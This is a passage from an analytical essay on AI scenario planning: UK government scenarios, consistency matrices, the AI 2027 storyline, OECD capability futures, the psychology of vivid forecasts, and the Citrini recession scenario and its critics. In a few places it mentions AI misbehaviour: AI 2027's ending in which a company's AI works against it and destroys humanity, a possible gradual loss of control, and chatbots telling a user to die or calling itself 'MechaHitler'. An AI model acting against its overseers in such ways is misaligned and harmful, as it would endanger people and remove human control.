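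The Centre grouped what remained into about ten typical futures, and 20 experts from outside the AI industry commented on the drafts. The Arms Race scenario originally ended in open conflict, but the experts argued that a long standoff was also possible, so the scenario now has both endings.

The British government had used a similar method in 2023. For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), officials reduced 27 uncertainties to five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. They gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 combinations. They tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted on these, and the top five became the scenarios. More than 70 experts contributed to the project overall.

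Officials removed 19 combinations that failed a test of coherence. The eight that lost the vote had passed this test, but experts were choosing a diverse and interesting set, so a future's absence from the final five does not mean it is unlikely. The office also avoided largely benign scenarios, partly because the set was meant to give policymakers difficult problems to work on.

### The 2026 revision

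The June 2026 edition has six uncertainties, because the Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption. A single axis could not show that AI can be widely used without replacing many workers. Officials also moved constraints such as compute shortages from the access axis to the capability axis, and rewrote the evidence for all six uncertainties. They updated four of the original themes and added a more positive scenario, Augmented Growth, but did not report another round of elimination and voting. They then tested the drafts in workshops and peer review.

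Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

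A 5 is not always good, since on labour displacement it means that AI has replaced large numbers of workers. The scale covers only what the authors consider plausible for 2030, so a 1 on adoption still means widespread use. The scores are rough judgements, and the report gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution and access in the main text but a 2 in an annex.

The scenarios leave out any policy response from the British government, so that officials can add a policy to each future and ask how well it would work. If a scenario already included a tax on AI companies, officials would find it harder to use that scenario to decide whether to introduce one. The drawback is that every scenario assumes the government does nothing, which the 2023 authors called implausible. It is also hard to keep British policy out completely. In Augmented Growth, the European Union and the Five Eyes countries have agreed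 on safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so it must have helped to set them.

The office also declines to estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that more data and probability calculations can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Without these estimates, officials are less tempted to plan only for the most likely scenario, but they also get no help in deciding how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off rather than Slow Burn.

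### A small consistency matrix

Testing outcomes in pairs saves a lot of work when there are many factors. Six factors with five possible scores each have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. They form only 15 pairs of factors, each with 25 pairs of scores, so an analyst makes 375 judgements. Ruling out a pair of scores also rules out every combination that contains it.

The matrix below is an example with three of the British factors and two outcomes for each. The judgements simplify the office's notes on how its uncertainties affect each other.

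| | Lower capability | Higher capability | Lower security | Higher security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower security** | fits | fits | | |
| **Higher security** | fits | strained | | |
| **Lower cooperation** | fits | fits | fits | ruled out |
| **Higher cooperation** | fits | strained | fits | fits |

Higher AI capability makes security harder to maintain because safety measures tend to lag behind it, and makes cooperation harder because countries may race for an advantage. The matrix rules out higher security with lower cooperation because, according to the office's notes, no country can guarantee security alone. It allows lower security with higher cooperation because accidents could push countries to work together.

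There are 2³ = 8 combinations. To match them to the published scenarios, we count a score of 3 or more in the next table as "higher".

| Capability | Security | Cooperation | Result | Published scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Lower | keep | Open Frontier |
| Lower | Lower | Higher | keep | |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | ruled out | |
| Lower | Higher | Higher | keep | Slow Burn |
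| Higher | Lower | Lower | keep | Take-Off |
| Higher | Lower | Higher | strained | |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | ruled out | Transformation Economy |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | strained | Augmented Growth |

An analyst who removes only the combinations with a "ruled out" pair keeps six but loses Transformation Economy. Removing the strained combinations too leaves four and also eliminates Augmented Growth. The British scenarios may still be coherent, because two-outcome factors are cruder than a five-point scale, and Transformation Economy does include serious misuse of AI. But the result depends heavily on whether the analyst reads "security usually needs cooperation" as a tendency or a rule.

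The same choice can determine how concentrated access to AI is in the scenarios. Adding access to the matrix, as either narrow or wide, doubles the combinations to 16, 12 of which satisfy the rule about security and cooperation. The office's notes suggest that higher capability would probably mean narrower access, because it takes so much compute and data. If the analyst makes this a rule as well, nine combinations remain, and every one with higher capability has narrow access. That pattern follows from the analyst's rule, though a reader might mistake it for a finding about advanced AI.

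Similarly, no published scenario with a capability score above 1 now has a distribution score above 3. In 2023, Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for both capability and access, but in 2026 the office merged it into Take-Off, which scores 2 for access. Yet the 2026 report also puts open-weight models only about three months behind closed ones, so a future with very capable and widely available AI seems plausible enough to include among the scenarios.

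A matrix like this cannot show one influence outweighing another. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses cross-impact balance analysis, which can show this because it gives each influence a positive or negative score. A combination is consistent if each of its outcomes gets at least as much total support as any alternative to that outcome. Suppose higher capability contributes −2 to higher security and higher cooperation contributes +3, while lower security gets no support from either. Higher security then has a total of +1 and can coexist with higher capability, as it does in Augmented Growth.

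Outcomes can be consistent with one another and still be impossible to reach in the time available. For subjects other than AI, *Polyscene* automates the search for a path to an outcome by specifying which events can happen in which circumstances and looking for possible sequences. In an example with six countries, each of the 15 pairs can be at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. With a limit of five events, the program found only eight different outcomes reachable from the situation at the start of 2021. Writers of AI scenarios mostly work out the sequence of events by hand, year by year.

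### One dated storyline

*AI 2027*, the forecast scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, begins with events rather than a list of combinations. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own research and has superhuman systems by the end of 2027. The authors described the first few months, asked what would probably happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They discarded that draft and started again. They had no particular ending in mind, but they arrived at the destruction of humanity. They later added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

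AI 2027 uses trend extrapolation to estimate quantities such as compute. Trends can't be used to predict whether a president would take control of an AI company, so for decisions like that the scenario draws on about 25 war games in which people played company leaders, governments and AI systems. Players can think of moves that a writer working alone would miss, though the results depend on who is playing and what the organisers tell them. More than 100 people also commented on the drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work.

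The fourth kind of evidence was a set of quantitative models. One estimated when AI would match the best human programmers at AI research while working faster and more cheaply. Another estimated how quickly more powerful systems would follow. It started with how long human researchers would take to reach each further milestone and divided that by how much AI had accelerated research:

calendar time = time needed by humans alone / speed-up from AI.

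If humans would need four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes about five months. The speed-up then increases at each milestone, so the later steps can be very short even if they would be extremely hard for humans. The dates therefore depend heavily on the assumed speed-ups, which nobody could measure directly because the systems did not exist.

In *AI 2027*, the models helped shape the story. The Centre for Future Generations mostly wrote its stories first and then chose numbers to match. It assumed that compute for the largest training run would initially grow 2.5-fold a year in its Plateau scenario and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Its charts make the scenarios easier to compare but aren't independent evidence for them.

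Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer a single concrete storyline because writing out every step makes them notice questions and connections they would miss in a general discussion. Specific claims also let others say exactly where they disagree and check later who was right. Sarma and colleagues report the same argument from supporters of this approach. Sceptics reply that a storyline can be implausible as a whole even when each step is plausible, but even an unlikely storyline can help people find where they disagree.

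A single storyline also has to commit to dates, which can mislead readers about what its writers believe. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance of having reached the milestone only passes 50% in 2030. *AI 2027* similarly treated 2027 as the most likely year when it was published, but its writers' median estimates were later, and Sarma and colleagues note that these have since moved towards 2030.

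### Varying capability alone

Hobbs and colleagues leave out most of this detail in their paper for the OECD. Their four futures differ only in how far AI capabilities progress by 2030. They describe capability with nine OECD indicators, including language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation. A score of 5 is roughly human level, and the best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each indicator. If progress stalls, the scores don't change. If it slows, four of them, including language and problem solving, rise by one point.

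The authors combined a literature review and expert interviews with extrapolations of how long a task AI can complete at least half the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert. For software engineering, the stalled future assumes that this length doubles once more, to four hours, and stops there. In the slower future, doubling continues but takes 30% longer each time. If the first doubling takes seven months, *n* doublings take

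7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months.

The 57 months from October 2025 to mid-2030 allow about 4.7 doublings, which turns two hours into about 50, close to the two days given in the paper. If the doubling time stayed at seven months, there would be about eight doublings and the result would be around 565 hours. A modest change in one assumption therefore changes the 2030 result elevenfold.

Hobbs and colleagues explain why each future might be plausible or implausible. They also offer historical comparisons, such as passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. Eight variants cover uneven progress, such as AI that reasons well but can't form lasting memories. But the lower end of the range was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, AI could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours, according to METR figures that the Government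 Office for Science cites. That is three times the length assumed for 2030 in the stalled future.

The narrow focus lets readers compare the futures on one scale and gives writers of other scenarios a starting point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, includes all four. But capability alone doesn't determine who benefits. In the British set, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability and could look the same on the OECD's indicators. Yet in one, employment is stable and real wages rise quickly, while in the other, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of those who lose their jobs to AI find new work.

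### Who controls AI in these futures

Hobbs and colleagues note that concentrating capital, compute and talent in a few companies could speed up or slow down AI development, but their four scenarios don't specify how many companies control the best systems. "Progress continues" could therefore refer to one company or fifty. By contrast, *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, a report for G7 policymakers, distinguishes a future led by the United States from a multipolar one.

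Özcan and colleagues build concentration into the Big AI scenario from the start. They assume that the cost of training shuts out newcomers, that the leading American companies control chips, cloud services and routes to customers, and that open-weight models face tight restrictions. They then explore what a few dominant companies might do. The scenario is not evidence that such companies will emerge, because its assumptions leave little room for any other outcome.

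One axis of the British scenarios is concentration. A low score means few companies and countries at the frontier, a large gap between closed and open-weight models, and high costs for users. These don't always go together. Transformation Economy scores 1 because two American companies have nearly all of the market, but the score doesn't reflect that AI is affordable for most purposes. If the two had 95% between them, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 95² / 2, or about 4,500, compared with just under 3,000 at most on Menlo Ventures' estimates of spending in 2025.

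*AI 2027* assumes that the world's AI compute grows about 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's about 3.4-fold, so compute becomes more concentrated as the leader's share grows by half every year. The leader, OpenBrain, has about 20% of the world's AI compute when the story splits into two endings. In the disastrous ending, a Chinese competitor is close behind and OpenBrain keeps going despite signs that its AI is working against it. In the hopeful ending, the American government gives OpenBrain most of its domestic rivals' compute, which raises its share to 50% and its contribution to the index for compute from 400 to 2,500. The extra lead gives OpenBrain time to build safer systems, but a small committee of officials and company leaders ends up with enormous power.

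These exercises also share people and data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Kokotajlo and one of his *AI 2027* co-authors advised the Centre for Future Generations, which also used that project's compute forecast as an upper limit for its own. Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, contributed to the Centre's scenarios and advised on the British revision.

Users can narrow the scenarios further. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set to test its plans for the health and care system. It assumed advanced AI and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was a reasonable way to focus on the largest changes, but it removed Open Frontier, the only one of the five scenarios in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

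## How scenarios affect the judgement of those who read them

If each step in a ten-step storyline has an 80% chance of happening, the whole storyline has only an 11% chance. Each step would need about a 93% chance for the whole to be as likely as not, and nobody is that certain about most steps in a story about AI in 2030. Readers notice whether one event follows naturally from another, but few multiply the probabilities, so a writer can make a story more convincing by adding details that also make it less likely.

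An outcome can be much more likely than any single scenario that leads to it. If five independent routes lead to the same outcome and each has an 11% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warned in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A reader who dismisses a disaster because one story about it seems far-fetched is making this mistake.

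### Why details are convincing

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

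Training helped with this question, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error on one version of it. Expertise in the subject didn't prevent the error either. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% put an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

Another experiment is closer to how people use scenarios. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and more than three times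 as high, 0.47%, for the suspension and invasion together.

Critics have argued that some of these errors come from how the questions are worded. As Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer held that many of them disappear if researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100 fit a description. Readers might also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one of the two statements, so, as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, none of them could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

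It's harder to rule out that the forecasters learned something from the longer version. People asked only about a suspension may not have thought of Poland. If mentioning an invasion alerted the others to a real danger, they were right to give a higher number, and the first group's 0.14% was too low. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong.

The size of the effect seems to depend on whether readers would have thought of the cause themselves. Forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller here because a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind. In another experiment, students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee to stop him talking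 to the police than that the suspect had killed an employee at all. A scenario may therefore have the most influence when it supplies a plausible cause that readers had overlooked. Such a scenario can also teach them the most, so a large change in their opinion doesn't show whether it informed or misled them.

### Imagining an event

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. The psychologist John Carroll reported in 1978 that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Neither group had received new evidence about the election.

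Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Of these, students who had read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, then thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who had read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Readers of AI scenarios may similarly overrate the likelihood of mass unemployment, which is easy to picture, and underrate the likelihood of a gradual, hard-to-picture loss of control over AI systems.

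Imagining can change behaviour too. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, some homeowners heard a description of the benefits of cable television, while others imagined enjoying those benefits themselves. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

### When every outcome seems more likely

Writers often recommend reading several contrasting scenarios so that no single one dominates. Philip Tetlock tested how this affects experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one exercise, experts estimated the chances of different futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and then worked through scenarios that led to those futures. Only one of the futures could happen, but the experts' probabilities then added up to more than 100%. Each story made its own ending seem more likely, and the experts didn't lower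 their estimates for the others to compensate.

Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate contradictions between them. The scenario exercise affected foxes more because they can usually see how a story might happen, whereas hedgehogs can dismiss one that conflicts with their big idea. It therefore did most harm to the group that forecast better elsewhere in the book.

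Suppose an expert gives each of four possible outcomes a 25% chance, then raises each to 40% after reading a story about it. The total is now 160%. Exactly one of the four must happen, so the expert overestimates them by an average of 15 percentage points whichever one occurs. Dividing each figure by the total restores the original 25%. But if the expert reads only one story, the figures might become 40%, 25%, 25% and 25%, and dividing by their total of 115% still leaves the first outcome at about 35%.

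This correction works only for outcomes that exclude one another. The British government's five AI scenarios can overlap, so a reader who gives them probabilities adding up to 160% hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Evidence that scenarios help

People are often too sure of their estimates, and scenarios might correct this by making more futures seem possible. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker, who had worked on scenarios at Shell, reported experiments in which people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. He argued that scenarios counteract overconfidence by exploiting other biases, including the conjunction fallacy.

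Widening ranges improves them only if they were too narrow to begin with. If someone's "90% ranges" contain the true value only half the time, and their errors follow a normal distribution, widening every range by half would raise this to about 69%, which is better but still too low. If the ranges were already accurate, widening them would only make them less informative. Schoemaker's study measured the width of the ranges, so it shows that people became less certain, but not that they became as uncertain as they should be.

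In an experiment published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning improved decision quality and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Reducing framing bias is a benefit, since a decision shouldn't depend on wording. But an exercise like this has no later outcome to compare the decisions with, so higher "decision quality" doesn't mean that the choices would have turned out well.

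Both studies leave open how scenarios affect people who know a field well. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested this in 2015 with experts judging long-term investments in transport infrastructure. They didn't find that using several scenarios changed the experts' confidence much. Experts became more favourable to an investment if it did well in the scenario they had used, and less favourable if it did badly. After using several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

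Preferring flexibility makes sense if the future is uncertain, though flexible options usually cost more. The other result is less reassuring, because an expert's opinion of a new port shouldn't depend on which scenario the organisers happened to hand out, unless the scenario drew attention to something the expert had missed. Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore influence the decision without giving any evidence about which future is likely.

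There is reasonable evidence that scenarios can make people less certain, less sensitive to wording and more interested in keeping their options open. None of these three studies measured whether scenarios improved people's predictions. The favourable results also come mostly from people who worked through scenarios in an organised exercise, while most readers of published AI scenarios read a single dramatic story.

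### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", attracted a great deal of attention on Wall Street in February 2026. The scenario is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

The trouble starts when AI coding tools let companies build their own versions of software they used to buy, which forces software firms to cut prices. Their customers are also laying off staff, so they need fewer software licences. The software firms respond by laying off their own staff and spending the savings on AI. By early 2027, AI agents are doing people's shopping, and companies such as DoorDash and Mastercard lose business because the agents always look for the lowest fee.

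In Citrini Research's scenario, white-collar workers who lose their jobs take worse-paid ones and spend less. Companies that sell to them then try to protect their profits by replacing more workers with AI. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake". The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and loans to software companies start to default soon afterwards. Life insurers hold many of those loans, so the losses spread to household savings and contribute to a crash in November. By June 2028, investors are worried that well-paid borrowers with excellent credit will stop paying their mortgages, while politicians argue about what to do.

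This chain has at least eight steps, from cheaper software to a slow government response. If each had an 80% chance given the previous ones, the whole story would have a 17% chance, and less if the dates also had to be right. Real company names, invented news headlines and exact figures make it seem much more likely than that. The figures also hide some of the assumptions. For example, Citrini Research says that white-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending, and that a 2% fall in their employment reduces this spending by 3–4%. If the 2% were typical white-collar workers and stopped all discretionary spending, it would fall by only 1.5% (0.02 × 75%). For a 3–4% fall, the job losses would have to be mainly among the highest earners, or people who still had jobs would have to cut back as well.

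### A market fall with several possible causes

The essay came out on Sunday, 22 February. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones by 821 points, or 1.7%, according to PBS News' *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

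There were other good reasons for shares to fall that day. On Saturday, President Trump had raised his planned temporary tariffs on imports from 10% to 15%. IBM fell by 13% after Anthropic described new programming capabilities for Claude Code, and another Anthropic tool hurt cybersecurity companies, as Wealth Professional reports in *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*. Traders did mention the essay as a factor, but they could have been wrong about why prices moved. The Financial Times, quoted the next day in Fortune (2026), thought that investors in an expensive market were looking for an excuse to sell.

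Economists can sometimes separate causes by looking at exactly when prices changed. That would be difficult here because both the tariff announcement and the essay came out at the weekend, so investors reacted to both when trading opened on Monday. Another approach is an event study, which estimates how a share usually moves with the market and then calculates

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

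*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applied this method to AI-exposed shares on 24 February and the trading days before and after. The steepest falls were among companies whose revenues AI threatened most directly, which suggests investors were distinguishing between business models instead of selling everything connected with AI. But the same companies were vulnerable to both Anthropic's announcements and Citrini's story. The method also subtracts market-wide movements, which is where fear of a general recession would show up.

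A better test would compare the companies named in Citrini Research's essay with similar companies that it didn't name. If DoorDash's shares fell much further than those of a delivery company with the same exposure to AI and tariffs, the essay would be the most likely reason. This would still measure only the effect of being named, not the essay's effect on the whole market.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Krugman accepted that the essay may have contributed to the fall, although it contained no new facts. He compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already anxious about the Depression and the threat of war. But readers can learn from a story that contains no new facts if it connects facts they hadn't considered together. An investor who knew about loans to software companies, but not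 that life insurers had financed them, had a reason to reconsider. As with the forecasters in Istanbul, a change of opinion could come from learning something or from the vividness of the story.

The effect of scenarios on policy is even harder to measure, because governments have no equivalent of a share price. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in a 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. This shows that a scenario can reach people in power, but not that it changed any of their decisions.

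### Citadel's reply

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days, partly with current data. Its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) reported that unemployment was 4.28%, job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year, and the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. These figures were good evidence that mass displacement hadn't begun, but weaker evidence against the scenario, in which unemployment rises sharply only later.

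Citadel Securities' other arguments concern the loop. One is that new technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the easiest uses run out. Another is that replacing office workers would take vastly more compute, which would push up its price until people became cheaper for some tasks. This could be the brake that Citrini Research left out, but it might not take effect soon. In the scenario, an AI agent that costs $200 a month does the work of a product manager paid $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. But the $200 is an assumption, and a company would also have to pay for supervision and mistakes.

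The most important disagreement is about demand. Citadel Securities argues that if output rises, someone must be buying it, so a boom in output can't coexist with a collapse in total demand. That is true by definition, but it doesn't rule out the scenario, because consumer spending can fall while investment in AI rises, and in Citrini's story total output does shrink in 2027. The outcome depends on who receives the money that workers lose and how much of it they spend.

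Citrini Research gives the example of a company that cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers receive $15 million more, and the company keeps $15 million. If the workers would have spent 90% of their lost wages, their spending falls by $27 million. If the suppliers and the company's owners spend or invest 60% of what they gain, they add back $18 million, so total demand falls by $9 million. If they spend or invest 90%, it doesn't fall at all. The company could also cut its prices, which would leave its customers more money for other things.

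Krugman thinks this second kind of outcome is much more likely. He thinks AI could cause a recession only if the people and companies that lose from it have large debts and have to cut spending more than the winners increase theirs, and he sees no evidence of that. Citrini's story includes heavily indebted software companies and homeowners, so they disagree partly about how large those debts are compared with the gains elsewhere.

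*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period around the start of the nineteenth century when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. This precedent supports the part of Citrini's case in which workers miss out on the gains from new technology, but not the part in which demand collapses, because output kept growing.

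### A scenario, not a prediction

Citrini Research anticipated its critics by calling its essay "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface and saying at the end that some of the events certainly won't happen. The essay was meant to explore a neglected risk, so it would be unfair to count every missed date as a failed forecast. But the firm's founder, James van Geelen, evidently took the central danger seriously, since he had been warning of a white-collar recession since at least April 2025, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (2026).

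A disclaimer may not do much to limit a story's influence. The people in Carroll's experiment knew that they were only imagining a Carter victory, but imagining it still affected their estimates. A probability would have been more useful to investors, because "not a prediction" is compatible with both a 2% and a 30% chance of the crisis, and they should prepare very differently for each.

The essay contains dated details that we can now check. In its scenario, US job openings have fallen below 5.5 million by October 2026, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each one. The actual number was 7.739 million, the highest in nearly two and a half years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). There were 1.09 openings for every unemployed person, or about 0.92 unemployed people per opening. The scenario's figures imply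 up to 9.4 million unemployed, compared with about 7.1 million in reality.

Citrini Research had suggested that spending data would lag by two or three quarters because well-paid workers have savings. This lag can't explain the job openings, since a fall in openings was one of the scenario's early signs. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years.

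The labour market isn't as healthy as those numbers suggest. PBS News's *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and that the government lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000. Unemployment has fallen partly because retirements and immigration restrictions are shrinking the workforce. Young people are finding it extremely hard to get work, and economists cite uncertainty about AI as one reason companies are leaving jobs unfilled. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026) notes that the financial sector has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025. That fits Citrini's story better, but the losses began nine months before the essay, and the figure doesn't show how many of them AI caused.

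The scenario's worst events are still in the future, so these data count against its timing more than its mechanism. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models a similar crisis, lists four developments that would together largely rule out such a crisis by 2028. Wages in occupations exposed to AI would grow at least as fast as average, and new kinds of jobs would appear as quickly as in earlier waves of automation. Prices would fall by more than AI holds down wages, and defaults on private loans and mortgages would not rise in the sectors most exposed to AI. The paper also finds that the government could prevent the fall in demand entirely by redistributing enough income quickly enough. Unemployment might then rise as Citrini Research described without causing the financial crisis in its story.

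## How indicator-based and scenario-based forecasts have held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in February 2026 that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in the scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In August, they and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to recalculate the scenario's dates (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). These percentages measure the speed of progress, not the share of predictions that came true.

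### How the pace multiplier works

A multiplier of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For a single milestone,

pace = months needed in the scenario / months needed in reality.

If a company reaches some level of revenue after six months in the scenario but after nine months in reality, the pace is 6 / 9, or 0.67. Dividing the number of months between publication and a later event by the pace gives the event's new distance from publication. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and in its scenario AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. This takeoff starts 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, it would start after 32 months, around the end of 2027, and by the same calculation end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly later on, which moved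 their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The result depends on how the graders average. In February they sorted their predictions into categories, such as compute and revenue, and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them are about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. For example, if the seven compute predictions averaged 95% and the other eight averaged 57.5%, the mean of all 15 would be 75%. If compute were one of six categories and the other five averaged 57.5% each, the mean of the categories would be 64%.

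Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the result that was less favorable to their scenario because their main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute will produce, and compute forecasts provide little evidence about that. The choice changes the start of the takeoff by 11 months. A pace of 0.58 puts it in April 2028, and a pace of 0.84 puts it in May 2027.

The increase from 65% to 75% doesn't by itself show that AI progress sped up, because the August figure covers a different set of predictions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions because they were old, and left out a prediction about Chinese compute for lack of data. Removing a benchmark that had fallen behind raises the average, while removing compute predictions that were on schedule lowers it.

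One measure, the extent to which AI speeds up software research, did badly in February because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. As an invented example, suppose the scenario has research going 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI at the start of the year and 1.3 times as fast by the end, but later estimates put the real figures at 1.0 and 1.12. Measured from the original starting point, AI has made 10% of the expected progress (0.02 / 0.2), but measured from the revised one it has made 60% (0.12 / 0.2). The first figure is lower because it includes the writers' error about the starting point, whereas the second measures only how well they judged the rate of change.

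In August, the forecasters' worst error concerned public awareness of AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they considered whether they should have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a good reason to exclude it from a forecast of AI capabilities, but not from a grade for the whole scenario. Dropping any measure after seeing the result also makes the grade harder to trust.

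### Hits, misses and near misses

Someone with no connection to the *AI 2027* team has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions. By April 2026, 14 were confirmed, three were ahead of schedule and ten were on track, a total of 27 (51%). Four were behind, 13 were only starting to show signs of coming true, and nine were too early to test. The share that were confirmed, ahead or on track rises to 61% (27 of 44) without the nine untestable predictions, and to 87% (27 of 31) if the 13 with only early signs are also left out.

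A count like this does not measure the pace of progress. If a model reaches a score 14 months after the forecast's publication instead of the predicted 12, the prediction has missed its date, but progress ran at 0.86 times the predicted pace. A scenario could also miss every date and still predict the order of events well.

The tracker's owner noticed that capabilities were mostly arriving late and dangers early. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in early 2026. The tracker matches Mythos to an AI system that appears in the story in early 2027, so it counts as almost a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also links Mythos to an earlier passage, set in late 2025, in which learning to code makes an AI a good hacker. By that comparison, Mythos was a few months late.

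Qualitative predictions leave even more room for judgement. The scenario predicted no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project calls this only a potential counterexample, because users had deliberately provoked some of Grok's behaviour and the prediction excluded such cases. The project also gives itself little credit for describing how companies train models to follow written rules, because this was already true when the scenario came out.

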